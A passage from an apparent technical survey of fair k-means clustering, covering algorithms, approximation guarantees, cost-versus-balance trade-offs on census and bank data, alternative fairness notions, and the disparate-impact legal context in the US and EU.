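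When groups differ in size, a person can have several partners, and the person's weighted averages with them can fall in different clusters. The exact solution then splits the person between those clusters. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues put each person in the cluster that held the largest fraction of that person, so the balance ended up slightly below the maximum.

The pairing step limits how much data the algorithm can handle, because the 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the Adult data form 529 million possible pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore pair people within the random blocks described earlier, each with about 1,024 people, so the running time grows in proportion to n. People can't be paired across blocks, but this restriction hardly raised the objective in their tests.

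### Coresets

A coreset, the small weighted subset introduced earlier, speeds up any of these methods that accept weighted points. Under a fairness constraint, an analyst can't simply join ordinary coresets of two halves of a dataset, because a clustering that is fair on the whole may be unfair on each half. Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler introduced fair coresets, which can be joined, in *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-Means Clustering* (2018). A computer can therefore read a dataset in pieces when the whole would not fit in its memory. Each point in a fair coreset represents members of only one group, so the balance constraint remains and the subset still needs a fair algorithm, whereas fairlets need only an ordinary one. *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* gives the size of this first construction as proportional to $\ell k\varepsilon^{-d-2}\log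 n$, for $\ell$ groups, $d$ features and an error of $\varepsilon$. At an error of 10%, each additional feature multiplies the size by ten. According to Mantuano and colleagues, Huang and others extended the construction in 2019 to several sensitive attributes at once.

### What theory guarantees

Fair k-means is NP-hard because it includes ordinary k-means as the case with a target balance of 0. Theorists therefore look for fast algorithms with an approximation factor, a number F such that the result's k-means objective is at most F times that of the best fair clustering on any dataset. Most of these algorithms run an ordinary k-means algorithm as a step, so their factors depend on that algorithm's own factor, ρ.

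Cheng and colleagues' algorithm has the lowest approximation factor so far. It solves a series of linear programs to find a fair fractional solution, which an ordinary k-means algorithm can then reduce to k clusters with a limited increase in the objective. If the ordinary algorithm has approximation factor ρ, the final objective is at most 2ρ + 1 + ε times the optimum, where ε can be as small as desired. When the number of features is fixed, fast k-means algorithms can bring ρ as close to 1 as desired, so the factor becomes 3 + ε.

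| Result | Factor | Factor for ρ near 1 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* | (2 + √ρ)² | 9 | Counts may be off by up to 3 |
| *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-Means Clustering* | 5.5ρ + 1 | 6.5 | Two groups of equal size |
| Song and colleagues | 4ρ + 1 | 5 | Split people, or counts off by up to 2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2ρ + 1 | 3 | Split people, or counts off by up to 2 |

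The table leaves out the arbitrarily small ε, and its limits on the counts apply to groups that don't overlap. Kim and colleagues also state a factor of ρ + 2, which would equal 3 for ρ = 1. It is safer not to read this as a factor for the k-means cost itself, because *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* proves a factor of that form for the square root of the cost, and Cheng and colleagues list no factor below 5 before their own result.

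Cheng and colleagues also prove that 3 is the best factor a fast algorithm can guarantee in fixed dimension unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This holds even if the points lie on a line and people may be split between clusters. Their hard cases require each group to make up at least half of every cluster, which more than two groups can do only if they overlap. For two equally large groups under perfect fairness, the problem on a line is easy because matching the groups in sorted order is optimal, and the rest is ordinary k-means on a line, which has a fast exact algorithm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that balancing men and women is as hard as the worst case.

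The guarantee also requires heavy computation. For a fixed number of features, each linear program has on the order of n² variables, or roughly 1.6 billion for the 40,004 bank customers.

Vakilian's algorithm meets the proportion limit exactly without splitting anyone between clusters. Within a cluster, no group may outnumber another by more than a factor t, where t is 1 divided by the target balance. A cluster meets this limit exactly when there is a whole number h such that every group has between h and t × h members. For t = 2, a cluster with 30, 45 and 60 members of three groups meets it with h = 30. When clusters merge, the sum of their h values works for the merged cluster. The algorithm can therefore arrange the ordinary centres in a tree and record one whole number for each branch, where earlier methods needed a count for every group. It finds the numbers that require the least movement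 between centres, then moves people until every cluster meets the limit.

The expected k-means objective is at most a constant times k log k times the optimum, for any t of at least 1 and any number of groups. The algorithm is the first fast one to guarantee exact fairness for k-means with more than two groups and t above 1. The factor for k-median is only log k. The extra k arises because k-means squares distances and the algorithm measures movements along chains of centres. A direct move of ten units adds 100 to the objective, but ten moves of one unit add only 10, so the chain can greatly underestimate the increase.

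### What a worst-case factor says about one dataset

An approximation factor compares an algorithm's result with the best fair clustering, while the price of fairness compares a fair clustering with the unconstrained one. A factor of 3 therefore doesn't mean that fairness at most triples the k-means objective. If two tight groups are far apart, even the best fair clustering has a price of fairness in the hundreds. The factor also doesn't predict how far the algorithm will be from the optimum on ordinary data, because it is a worst-case bound over all datasets. MPFC has no approximation factor, yet it found every fair optimum that an exact solver could certify on the 21-point datasets.

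Some approximation factors are so large that they are almost no guide to practice. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (Funk, Hennes and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the centres be data points, with a set number from each group. Its factor for k-means is about 325, or about 101 for ordinary straight-line distances. This is the first proof that a constant limit holds for every dataset under this combination of constraints, but it doesn't suggest that an analyst should expect an objective 100 times too high.

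A lower limit on the objective computed from the data is usually much more informative than the approximation factor. In the example of the eight people side by side, suppose an algorithm with a factor of 9 returns the clustering with an objective of 67. The factor guarantees only that the best fair clustering has an objective of at least 7.4, which is less than the unconstrained objective of 12. The optimal pairing of As with Bs gives a lower limit of 62, so the clustering is at most 8% above the optimum.

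## How fast does the loss fall when the requirement is relaxed?

Allowing clusters to be only nearly proportional often removes much of the increase in the k-means objective, but on some datasets it removes almost none. How the analyst loosens the constraint affects how precisely they can choose a trade-off between the objective and fairness.

### Four ways to loosen the constraint

Mantuano and colleagues set the target balance at $1-\lambda$ times the dataset balance, where λ is the tolerance. The analyst thus directly sets the worst ratio that any cluster may have, and one λ covers several sensitive attributes at once. When two groups differ in size, this rule limits the smaller group's minimum share more tightly than its maximum share. For the married and single bank customers, a tolerance of 0.1 requires every cluster to be at least 30% single, close to the overall 32%, but permits a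 small cluster that is 70% single.

Share bounds keep each group's share of every cluster between a minimum $\beta_g$ and a maximum $\alpha_g$. In their experiments, Esmaeili and colleagues set these to $(1-\delta)$ and $(1+\delta)$ times the group's overall share. On Adult, where a third of the people are women, δ = 0.1 allows 30% to 36% women and a balance as low as 0.42, which is 86% of the maximum possible balance. For two equal groups, the same δ allows 45% to 55% and a balance as low as 0.82.

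A soft penalty replaces the limit with a second term in the cost. *Variational Fair Clustering* minimises

$$\text{cost}+w\sum_{j}\sum_{g}u_g\log\frac{u_g}{P_{gj}}$$

where $u_g$ is the required share of group $g$ and $P_{gj}$ is its share in cluster $j$. The inner sum is 0 when the shares match and grows without limit as a group disappears from the cluster. The analyst sets only the weight $w$, and both the cost and the balance follow from it.

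A cost cap turns the problem around. Esmaeili and colleagues fix the highest acceptable cost $U$ and minimise the violations $\Delta_g$ under it:

$$\text{cost}\le U,\qquad(\beta_g-\Delta_g)|C_j|\;\le\;|C_j\cap G_g|\;\le\;(\alpha_g+\Delta_g)|C_j|$$

These methods minimise either the largest $\Delta_g$ or the sum of $\Delta_g$ over groups. The analyst knows in advance how high the k-means objective can be, but not how fair the clustering will be.

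### The curves on real data

Mantuano and colleagues clustered the same data at three levels of strictness. The table gives the price of fairness for their best method on each dataset.

| Data | k | Balance without a constraint | Price, strict | Price, medium | Price, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (targets 0.90, 0.75, 0.50) | 5 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| | 10 | 0.46 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
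| | 15 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Bank, 40,004 customers (tolerances 1%, 10%, 30%) | 5 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| | 15 | 0.07 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The loss rises faster as the balance requirement gets stricter. On the census data with 15 clusters, each 0.1 of balance raises the loss by about 2 percentage points between balances of 0.36 and 0.50, and by about 4 between 0.75 and 0.90. On the bank data with 15 clusters, each 0.1 adds 3.6 points up to a balance of 0.33 and about 8 points above 0.42.

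A balance target below the balance of the unconstrained clustering does not raise the k-means objective, so it makes sense to run ordinary k-means first. With 15 clusters on the census data, a tolerance above about 0.6 has no effect.

A weaker algorithm exaggerates the benefit of relaxing the requirement. On the census data with 15 clusters, S-MPFC, which assigns whole batches of points, raises the loss by 36%, 25% and 9% as the target loosens from 0.90 to 0.50. That is a drop of 27 percentage points, compared with 13 for the better method.

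### Why the last steps are expensive on some data and not on others

Reassigning points near the boundary between two clusters raises the objective least, so those points move first, and each further move takes a point from deeper inside its cluster. A stricter target also affects more clusters, because more of them fall short of it.

Suppose 1,000 people, 500 each from groups A and B, are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2 and split into two clusters at the midpoint. The left cluster contains 60% of group A but only 40% of group B. Equalizing these shares requires reassigning 100 people near the boundary to the other cluster, which raises the k-means loss by 20%. Reassigning 50 people raises it by only 5%, because half as many people move and they are half as far from the boundary on average. The increase grows with the square of the number of people reassigned, so closing 90% of the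 gap raises the loss by 16%.

The bank data behave much like this. With 15 clusters, raising the tolerance from 1% to 10% leaves 82% of the increase in the loss, and raising it to 30% leaves 48%. If the increase grew with the square of the target balance, these figures would be 83% and 50%. The match may be partly luck, since balance measures only the worst cluster, not the number of moves.

When clusters are compact and far apart, nearly every move adds about the same amount to the loss, because even the points nearest the boundary are far from it. In the earlier example with centres 10 apart and a 55/45 split, the 50 moves that raise the loss least add about 3.2 per point with the centres fixed, and the 25 that raise it least add about 1.45. Closing half the gap therefore raises the loss by 45% as much as closing all of it, compared with a quarter in the example on a line.

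The last steps can even be the cheapest. Take the earlier example with all of group A at 0 and all of group B at 10, in equal numbers. A cluster with a fraction $f$ of its members at one end has a mean cost of $100f(1-f)$, so with two or more clusters the lowest cost at balance $b$ is

$$100\,\frac{b}{(1+b)^2}$$

The loss is 22.2 per point at a balance of 0.5 and 25 at perfect fairness, and it falls substantially only when the balance is near 0. Once a cluster has points at both ends, its centre is far from all of them, and mixing the cluster further adds little to the loss.

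### Why a weight is a poor control

The simplest soft penalty, which adds $w(1-b)$ to the cost per point in proportion to the shortfall in balance, also fails on this example. Because the curve bends downwards, the total is always lowest at one of its ends, and no weight gives a balance of 0.5. With a weight of 24, the best clustering is completely separated, and with a weight of 26 it is perfectly fair. The logarithmic penalty avoids this jump because it grows without limit as a group disappears, but it has other problems.

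*Variational Fair Clustering* gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster, updates these probabilities repeatedly, and finally puts everyone in their most probable cluster. In each update, the penalty acts as a discount on the squared distance to a cluster where the person's group falls short. With the settings used in the experiments, the discount for a member of group $g$ is

$$\frac w2\left(\frac{u_g}{|C_j\cap G_g|}-\frac1{|C_j|}\right)$$

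In a cluster of 3,000 people with 600 women and a required share of 33%, a weight of 9,000 gives women a discount of about 1. In a cluster ten times larger with the same shares, the discount would be 0.1. The weight must therefore grow with the dataset. The experiments used 10 for 400 artificial points, 9,000 for the 32,561 Adult records and 500,000 for 2.5 million census records.

The paper recommends trying several weights in parallel and keeping the smallest one that meets a chosen limit on unfairness. On Adult, though, the clustering objective fluctuated erratically for weights below about 4,000, possibly because k-means got stuck in poor solutions.

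Kim and colleagues looked for the highest balance this method could reach. It reached 0.749 out of a possible 0.969 on a sample of 20,000 census records, and 0.568 out of a possible 0.649 on their bank data. The best balance on the census sample came at the largest weight they tried, 2,000, so a larger weight might have done better. Relative to the number of records, 2,000 is half the weight used in the original census experiment. Without length normalisation, the method failed on the census sample at every weight they tried. Its updates contain an exponential of the clustering cost, and with 66 features that exponential became too large for the computer to represent.

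The order-and-cut method, which Li and others published in 2024, uses a weight in a different part of the algorithm. It arranges all the points in a sequence and cuts the sequence into clusters. The weight, α, sets the mix between an ordering that keeps similar points together and one that makes each stretch of the sequence fair. Mantuano and colleagues ran the method on the 5,000 bank customers, where the highest possible balance is 0.19.

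| k | α | Balance | Cost of order-and-cut | Cost of MPFC at the same balance or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.120 | 182.82 | 182.87 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 208.90 | 183.60 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.183 | 336.21 | 183.40 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.017 | 97.32 | 96.85 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 163.36 | 96.85 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.000 | 198.24 | 96.85 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 0.150 | 202.39 | 97.58 |

With 15 clusters, raising α from 0 to 1.5 doubled the objective and eliminated what little balance there was. MPFC, which imposes the target as a hard constraint, reached a balance of 0.150 with an objective less than 1% above its lowest. The order-and-cut curve therefore reflects how the algorithm behaves and is little evidence of how much fairness raises the objective on this data.

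Liu and Vicente (2021), in *A Stochastic Alternating Balance k-Means Algorithm for Fair Clustering*, alternate between ordinary k-means updates on small random batches and swaps that improve balance. They argue against minimizing a weighted sum of loss and balance because the two differ too much in size for an analyst to choose sensible weights in advance, and because a weighted sum is not guaranteed to find the whole trade-off curve. Each swap exchanges a point from the over-represented group in the least balanced cluster for a point from the under-represented group in another cluster. Swapping with the nearest cluster raises the loss less than swapping with the best-balanced one.

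The numbers of updates and swaps per round act as the weights. The algorithm runs many combinations of these numbers in parallel and discards any clustering that another one beats on both loss and balance. An analyst can choose from the remaining clusterings but can't request a particular balance.

### Exempting a fraction of the pairs

Kim and colleagues' alignment method pairs people across groups while it looks for centres. A controlled version exempts a chosen fraction ε of the pairs from matching. Matched pairs still share a cluster, while each member of an exempt pair joins its nearest centre. In every round, a third step recalculates each pair's contribution to the objective and exempts the pairs that contribute most.

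Matched pairs add equal fractions of both groups to each cluster, so only the exempt pairs can create a gap between the groups, and that gap is at most ε. Kim and colleagues instead give ε as the limit on the sum of the differences, which is twice the gap. Their limit can't be right at ε = 1, where the method becomes ordinary k-means and the sum can reach 2.

The analyst controls the total mismatch remaining between the groups, but only indirectly the balance of the worst cluster. With ten equal clusters and ε = 0.05, for example, one cluster could hold 10% of the men and 5% of the women, which would halve its balance.

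The rule for choosing exempt pairs could be better. It ranks pairs by their loss when matched, but an exemption saves only the difference between that loss and the loss when each person is assigned to their nearest centre. For example, the rule exempts two outliers at the same spot, 10 units from the nearest centre, before an A and a B sitting on two different centres 6 units apart. Exempting the outliers saves nothing, because their loss is 100 per person either way, while exempting the other pair reduces their loss from 18 per person to 0.

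On the Adult dataset, perfect matching gave a balance of 0.493 and raised the objective by 11%, while the controlled version gave a balance of 0.473 and raised it by 6%. Giving up 4% of the balance removed almost half of the increase.

### Capping the cost

Esmaeili and colleagues run ordinary k-means for the centres, then look for the smallest violations that some assignment can achieve under the cap. A single linear program can't find them because each $\Delta_g$ multiplies a cluster size that is also unknown, but a linear program can check whether a valid assignment exists for any fixed violations. If all groups have the same violation limit, a binary search finds the smallest one to within 0.8 percentage points after about seven checks.

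Rounding the result to whole people changes each count by at most one. In a cluster of size $L$, this adds at most $2/L$ to the violation, or 1.3 percentage points for the smallest cluster in the experiments, which had 159 people. The cap on cost holds exactly when the centres are fixed. When they are free, the guarantee allows a cost of up to three times the cap, even with optimal ordinary centres. The paper's cost is the square root of the k-means cost used here, so a cap of 1.2 allows a 44% rise in the k-means cost, and the factor of three becomes nine.

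With sex as the protected attribute, violations on Adult and a census sample fell towards zero as the cap rose, and were smaller with fewer clusters. With five racial groups on Adult, some groups needed a much higher cap than others before their violations shrank.

Kim and colleagues ran the method with a cap of 1.2 but reported costs of 3.3 times the unconstrained cost on their bank data and 2.5 times on the census sample, so the cap can't have applied to the cost they measured.

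This formulation can also leave part of the budget unused. Each $\Delta_g$ measures only the violation in the worst cluster, so if that cluster cannot improve within the cap, improving the others does not lower $\Delta_g$. Summing the violations over all clusters would fix this, but Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can approximate that version well unless P = NP.

### The exact curve for fixed centres

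Hakim, Stoica and colleagues, in *The Fairness-Quality Trade-off in Clustering*, compute the whole trade-off curve between loss and fairness at once. Balance and similar measures depend only on how many members of each group are in each cluster, a table of counts that the paper calls a pattern. Their algorithm adds people one at a time and stores the lowest-loss assignment for every pattern possible so far. To extend a pattern by one person, it tries each cluster for that person and looks up the stored loss of the rest. At the end it sorts the patterns by loss and keeps each one that is fairer than every pattern with a lower loss.

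We can do this by hand, even with free centres, because there are only eight people on the line, with group A at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and group B at 4, 7, 8 and 9.

| Balance | Cheapest clusters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {7, 8, 9} | 12 |
| 1/3 | {0, 1, 2, 4} and {3, 7, 8, 9} | 29.5 |
| 1/2 | {0, 1, 4} and {2, 3, 7, 8, 9} | 47.5 |
| 1 | {0, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9} | 66 |

In each row, one more A moves to the right, which raises the objective by about 18. Here the last step raises it only slightly more than the first and also doubles the balance.

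For $l$ groups, the method's running time is proportional to $k\,n^{l(k-1)}$, which limits it to tiny problems. With 1,000 people in two groups, that is 2 million steps for two clusters, 3 trillion for three and about $5\times10^{24}$ for five. If the centres come from an optimal ordinary k-means solution, every point on the true curve has a counterpart that is at least as fair and has an objective at most nine times as large.

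For two groups, Hakim and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the absolute difference between the groups' counts in each cluster. This measure has a fast exact algorithm when the centres are fixed. When the groups are equally large, the sum is twice the minimum number of points that must move to reach perfect fairness. The total mismatch is therefore easier to trade against the k-means loss than the balance of the worst cluster.

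### When the exact target is impossible

Exact proportions are usually impossible on real data. Suppose two groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ members, and let $g$ be the greatest common divisor of $n_0$ and $n_1$. A cluster that matches the overall shares exactly must contain a multiple of $n_0/g$ members of the first group and the same multiple of $n_1/g$ members of the second, so at most $g$ clusters can match. For the 27,214 married and 12,790 single customers, $g = 2$, so at most two clusters can match exactly. For the 2.5 million census records, $g = 1$, so only one can.

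Mantuano and colleagues therefore replace the dataset balance with a rounded value before applying the tolerance:

$$\frac{\lfloor n_{\min}/k\rfloor}{\lceil n_{\max}/k\rceil}$$

The target is the smallest group's average count per cluster, rounded down, divided by the largest group's, rounded up. Splitting every group as evenly as possible over the clusters always reaches this target, so a solution exists. With 15 clusters of bank customers, rounding lowers the target only from 0.4700 to 0.4694.

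The rounding matters when groups are small. For the earlier case of three groups of seven people in eight clusters, the formula gives 0, which removes the requirement. The formula can also lower the target unnecessarily, because it is based on clusters of equal size. Ten As and twenty Bs in seven clusters get a target of 1/3, but the full 1/2 is achievable with six clusters of one A and two Bs and a seventh of four As and eight Bs.

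Share bounds can also be impossible to meet in small clusters. A range of 45% to 55% rules out every odd cluster size up to nine. In a cluster of five, for example, a group would need between 2.25 and 2.75 members. A soft penalty always has a solution, and so does a cap on the objective that is no lower than its unconstrained value.

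## When is a fairness guarantee worth the loss in cluster quality?

A trade-off curve shows how much the k-means objective rises at each level of strictness of the fairness constraint. Whether that rise is worth accepting depends on what distance to a centre means for the people in the clusters, and on how their cluster assignment affects them.

### What a higher cost means for people

In *Fair Clustering*, Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) distinguish two traditions of clustering. In operations research, the points are people and the centres are places that serve them, such as schools, hospitals and fire stations. The distances are how far people travel, so a higher cost is a direct loss to them. In machine learning, the analyst wants to find groups of similar records, and the k-means cost is only a proxy for how well the clustering does this.

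Suppose the eight people on a line live along a road, and each walks to a service point at the centre of their cluster. When groups A and B alternate, the total walk is 8 units under the unconstrained clustering and 10 under the perfectly fair one. The k-means objective rises by 58% but the total walk by only 25%, because k-means squares the distances. Group A does all the extra walking, with its total rising from 4 to 6 while group B's stays at 4. When the groups live side by side, perfect fairness raises each group's total from 4 to 11, with six of the eight people walking farther and nobody walking less.

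When a company uses clusters to decide which offer to mail each customer, the customers don't have to travel to a cluster centre. The loss of compactness falls first on the company, because its offers fit the members of each cluster less well. Customers care mainly about which offers they can get, and if a cluster contains no single people, no single person gets its offer. Simoes, P and MacCarthaigh (2024) make a similar distinction in *Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering*. They consider equal proportions appropriate when decisions depend only on cluster membership, and distance critical when the centres themselves matter, as with polling sites.

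| Use | Who bears a larger distance | What the group shares affect |
|---|---|---|
| Siting clinics or polling places | Each person, through a longer journey | Who shares a site |
| Assigning pupils to schools | Each pupil, through a longer journey | How mixed each school is |
| Sending offers by segment | Mostly the sender, through less relevant offers | Who can receive each offer |
| Finding types of patient | Patients, through a less accurate type | Whether real differences between groups stay visible |

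The last use is a poor fit for equal proportions. Dickerson and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Chierichetti and colleagues, for testing balanced clustering on hospital records of diabetes patients. Differences between sexes or ethnic groups can be medically informative, and a clustering that mixes the groups evenly may hide them.

### The case for a hard constraint

Group proportions are easy to audit. An auditor needs only a table of counts by cluster and group, not the features, their scaling or the algorithm. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* calls such requirements distance-agnostic. But the table covers only one step of a decision. A bank could balance its clusters perfectly and then apply a credit check within each one that turns down mostly single people. Dickerson and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento, who showed that a sequence of fair steps does not always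 give a fair result.

A hard constraint also holds no matter how much it raises the k-means objective. A soft penalty usually has a limited size, so if two groups lie far enough apart, the lowest sum of objective and penalty leaves them in separate clusters. The groups then stay apart in the datasets where they differ most. This matters most when the person who sets the penalty's weight gains from setting it low. When nobody does, being able to give up on mixing can be an advantage. For example, enforcing equal shares on the side-by-side road wouldn't help residents if the only effect were a longer walk.

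A fairness guarantee also benefits small groups. The k-means cost counts everyone equally, so a group with 1% of the people has little influence on where the centres go, and a cluster may contain none of its members. Requiring a minimum share of the group in every cluster prevents this. The requirement often adds little to the total cost, because the lower bound it places on that cost is proportional to the product of the two groups' shares, which is small when one group is small.

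However, a low total can hide a large loss for the small group. Suppose the small group makes up a share $s$ of a perfectly fair cluster, and the two groups' average positions are a distance $W$ apart. The centre is the average of all the points, so it lies $sW$ from the large group's average position and $(1-s)W$ from the small group's. In the water-treatment data, where attack readings make up 5.8% of the points, the small group's average is 16 times as far from the centre as the large group's, even when the cluster has exactly the right proportions.

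### The case against

Dickerson and colleagues argue that the usual fairness notions can make people worse off. In one of their examples, two compact clusters contain only members of the blue group, and balancing them sends most people in both groups to a distant centre. They suggest this could happen with school assignment, because race often correlates with where people live. The price of fairness would reveal this particular failure because the clustering objective rises steeply, which is a reason to compute the price before adopting the constraint.

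The problem in their second example is harder to detect. Two perfectly fair clusterings have almost the same total k-means objective, but one puts the red group far from its centres and the other does this to the blue group. Researchers almost never report the increase in the objective separately for each group, so the usual figures would not distinguish the two clusterings. An analyst who splits the objective by group can easily fix this by choosing the near-optimal clustering that spreads the increase more evenly.

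They also prove that no uniform rule is best when mixing the groups increases distances to the centres much more in one region than in another. Their example has two distant regions and four clusters. Each person's utility is 3 minus their distance to the centre, plus 3 times the balance of their cluster. Mixing the groups puts people at least 7 units from a centre in the first region, but adds at most one unit to their distance in the second. Equal proportions in every cluster give each group an average utility of at most 2, while mixing only in the second region gives each group at least 3.

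The result depends on how much people value mixing. If a perfectly mixed cluster were worth more than 6 units instead of 3, mixing could also be worthwhile in the region where it raises the objective more. A planner who rejects equal proportions because the loss in cluster quality is too large needs evidence of how much people value mixing, and Dickerson and colleagues recommend asking the people affected.

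Fair clustering can also cause problems when analysts use the clusters afterwards. Analysts often find anomalies by flagging points far from their centre. After fair clustering, some points are far away only because of the constraint, and if most of them belong to one group, the analyst will flag that group disproportionately. An analyst who fits a simple model to each cluster also relies on the cluster's members being alike. Dickerson and colleagues give an example in which one linear classifier per cluster makes no errors after ordinary clustering but many after fair clustering. In most cases the analyst can avoid both problems by keeping two clusterings, an unconstrained one for describing the data and a fair one for allocating things to people.

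### Other notions of fairness

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, minimise the average k-means cost of whichever group has the higher average. They found that ordinary k-means gives women in the Adult data an average cost up to 15% higher than men's. Their algorithm still assigns everyone to the nearest centre, as Lloyd's algorithm does, and changes only how the centres move. With two groups, the best centre of a cluster lies on the line between the two groups' averages in that cluster, where a quick search finds it. The algorithm made the two groups' average costs equal or nearly equal, and raised the overall k-means cost by at most 2.2% on Adult, 0.3% on credit card data and 4.1% on photographs of faces.

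Two groups can have equal average costs even when their shares of each cluster are very different. On the side-by-side road, the unconstrained clustering already gives both groups an average cost of 1.5, the lowest possible, although one cluster has no As at all. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* proves that on some datasets, no clustering can have roughly proportional clusters and also come within a fixed factor of the lowest achievable cost for the worse-off group. Two tight groups far apart are an example.

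Simoes and colleagues object that a group's good results in one cluster can mask bad ones in another. They add to the k-means cost a term for the worst-off group in each cluster. In the left cluster of the side-by-side example, that group is the single B, whose squared distance is 4, while the As there average 1.5. On the Adult and credit card data, with 3 to 12 clusters, their method consistently reduced the disparities within clusters for a comparatively small rise in the k-means cost. The method of Ghadiri and colleagues sometimes left larger disparities within clusters than ordinary k-means did. However, Simoes and colleagues' method left the group that was worst off overall farther from its centres than ordinary k-means did.

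Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, combine distance and proportions in one number for each group:

$$D_h=\frac{\lambda\,\mathcal D_h+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal V_h}{n_h}$$

Here $\mathcal D_h$ is the sum of squared distances for group $h$, and $n_h$ is the group's size. $\mathcal V_h$ is how far the group's share of each cluster falls outside an allowed range, multiplied by the cluster's size and summed over all clusters. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The Rawlsian objective minimises the largest $D_h$, and the Utilitarian objective minimises the sum of all the $D_h$.

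The clustering that minimises this objective can still ignore group proportions entirely. For example, suppose two equally large, tight groups lie a distance $R$ apart, with two clusters and no tolerance. Separating the groups gives each a $D_h$ of $1-\lambda$, and mixing them perfectly gives each $\lambda R^2/4$. Partial mixing never beats the better of these two options. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the objective is lowest under perfect mixing when $R$ is below 2 and under complete separation when $R$ is above 2.

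Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on Adult, credit card and census data with 4 to 15 clusters. Their Rawlsian method scored better than ordinary k-means, socially fair k-means and the method of Esmaeili and colleagues, which caps the clustering objective. With λ at 0.5, their Utilitarian method scored about the same as the capped method. The scores were values of the new welfare objectives, which the rival methods don't minimise, so the new methods were likely to score better. Only the capped method aimed at group proportions, and its limit was 1.5 times the unconstrained clustering objective. None of the rivals imposed hard proportions, so the experiments don't show how a welfare objective compares with a hard constraint.

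The same λ also means different things on different datasets. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each dataset so that the distance term and the proportion term were about equal under ordinary k-means. In the Utilitarian version, a λ of 0.5 then makes a 1% rise in the distance term roughly offset a 1% fall in the original violations, whether those violations were large or trivial.

| Notion | What it controls | Reported rise in k-means cost | What it leaves open |
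|---|---|---|---|
| Hard proportions | Group shares in every cluster | 0% to 19% (married and single bank customers) | Each group's distances |
| Ghadiri and colleagues | Average cost of the worse-off group | 0.3% to 4.1% at most, by dataset | Group shares |
| Simoes and colleagues | Worst-off group in each cluster | Small | Group shares, overall averages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weighted mix of distance and shares | None; they report the new objectives | Both, depending on λ |

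The figures come from different data and features, so they don't rank the methods.

### The legal position

Chierichetti and colleagues modelled balance on the legal idea of disparate impact, but neither US nor EU law sets a general requirement of equal group shares in clusters. Courts look at how a practice affects people and whether the organisation can justify it.

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate-impact liability in the United States to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. An employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A fair clustering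 that raises the k-means objective by 2% could support such a case, but an employer would have a much better reason to refuse one that triples it.

The federal government has since withdrawn much of its support for disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In June, the Transportation Department said it was rescinding part of its own rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department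 Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's interpretation of the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII is unconstitutional. The department said the commission's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion also takes a much looser view of business necessity, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and any alternative the worker proposes would have to be equally effective. On that reading, even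 a small rise in the k-means objective might be enough to rule out a fair clustering as an alternative.

The opinion does not change the statute, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims can still be brought. The Supreme Court has also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. For lenders, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own.

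A hard constraint can itself create legal risk. Fair k-means uses the protected attribute to assign people, so two people with otherwise identical features can end up in different clusters because one is a man and the other a woman. If the cluster decides who gets a job interview or a loan, that may count as intentional discrimination. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of its racial results, without strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

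Under EU Council Directive 2000/43/EC, an apparently neutral rule or practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply much the same test to sex, and at work also to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Better clusters could be part of a legitimate aim, but the organisation would have to show that it needs the unequal clustering to achieve that aim. This is hard to show if a proportional clustering raises the k-means objective by 2%, and easier if it triples it.

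### A procedure, applied to the bank data

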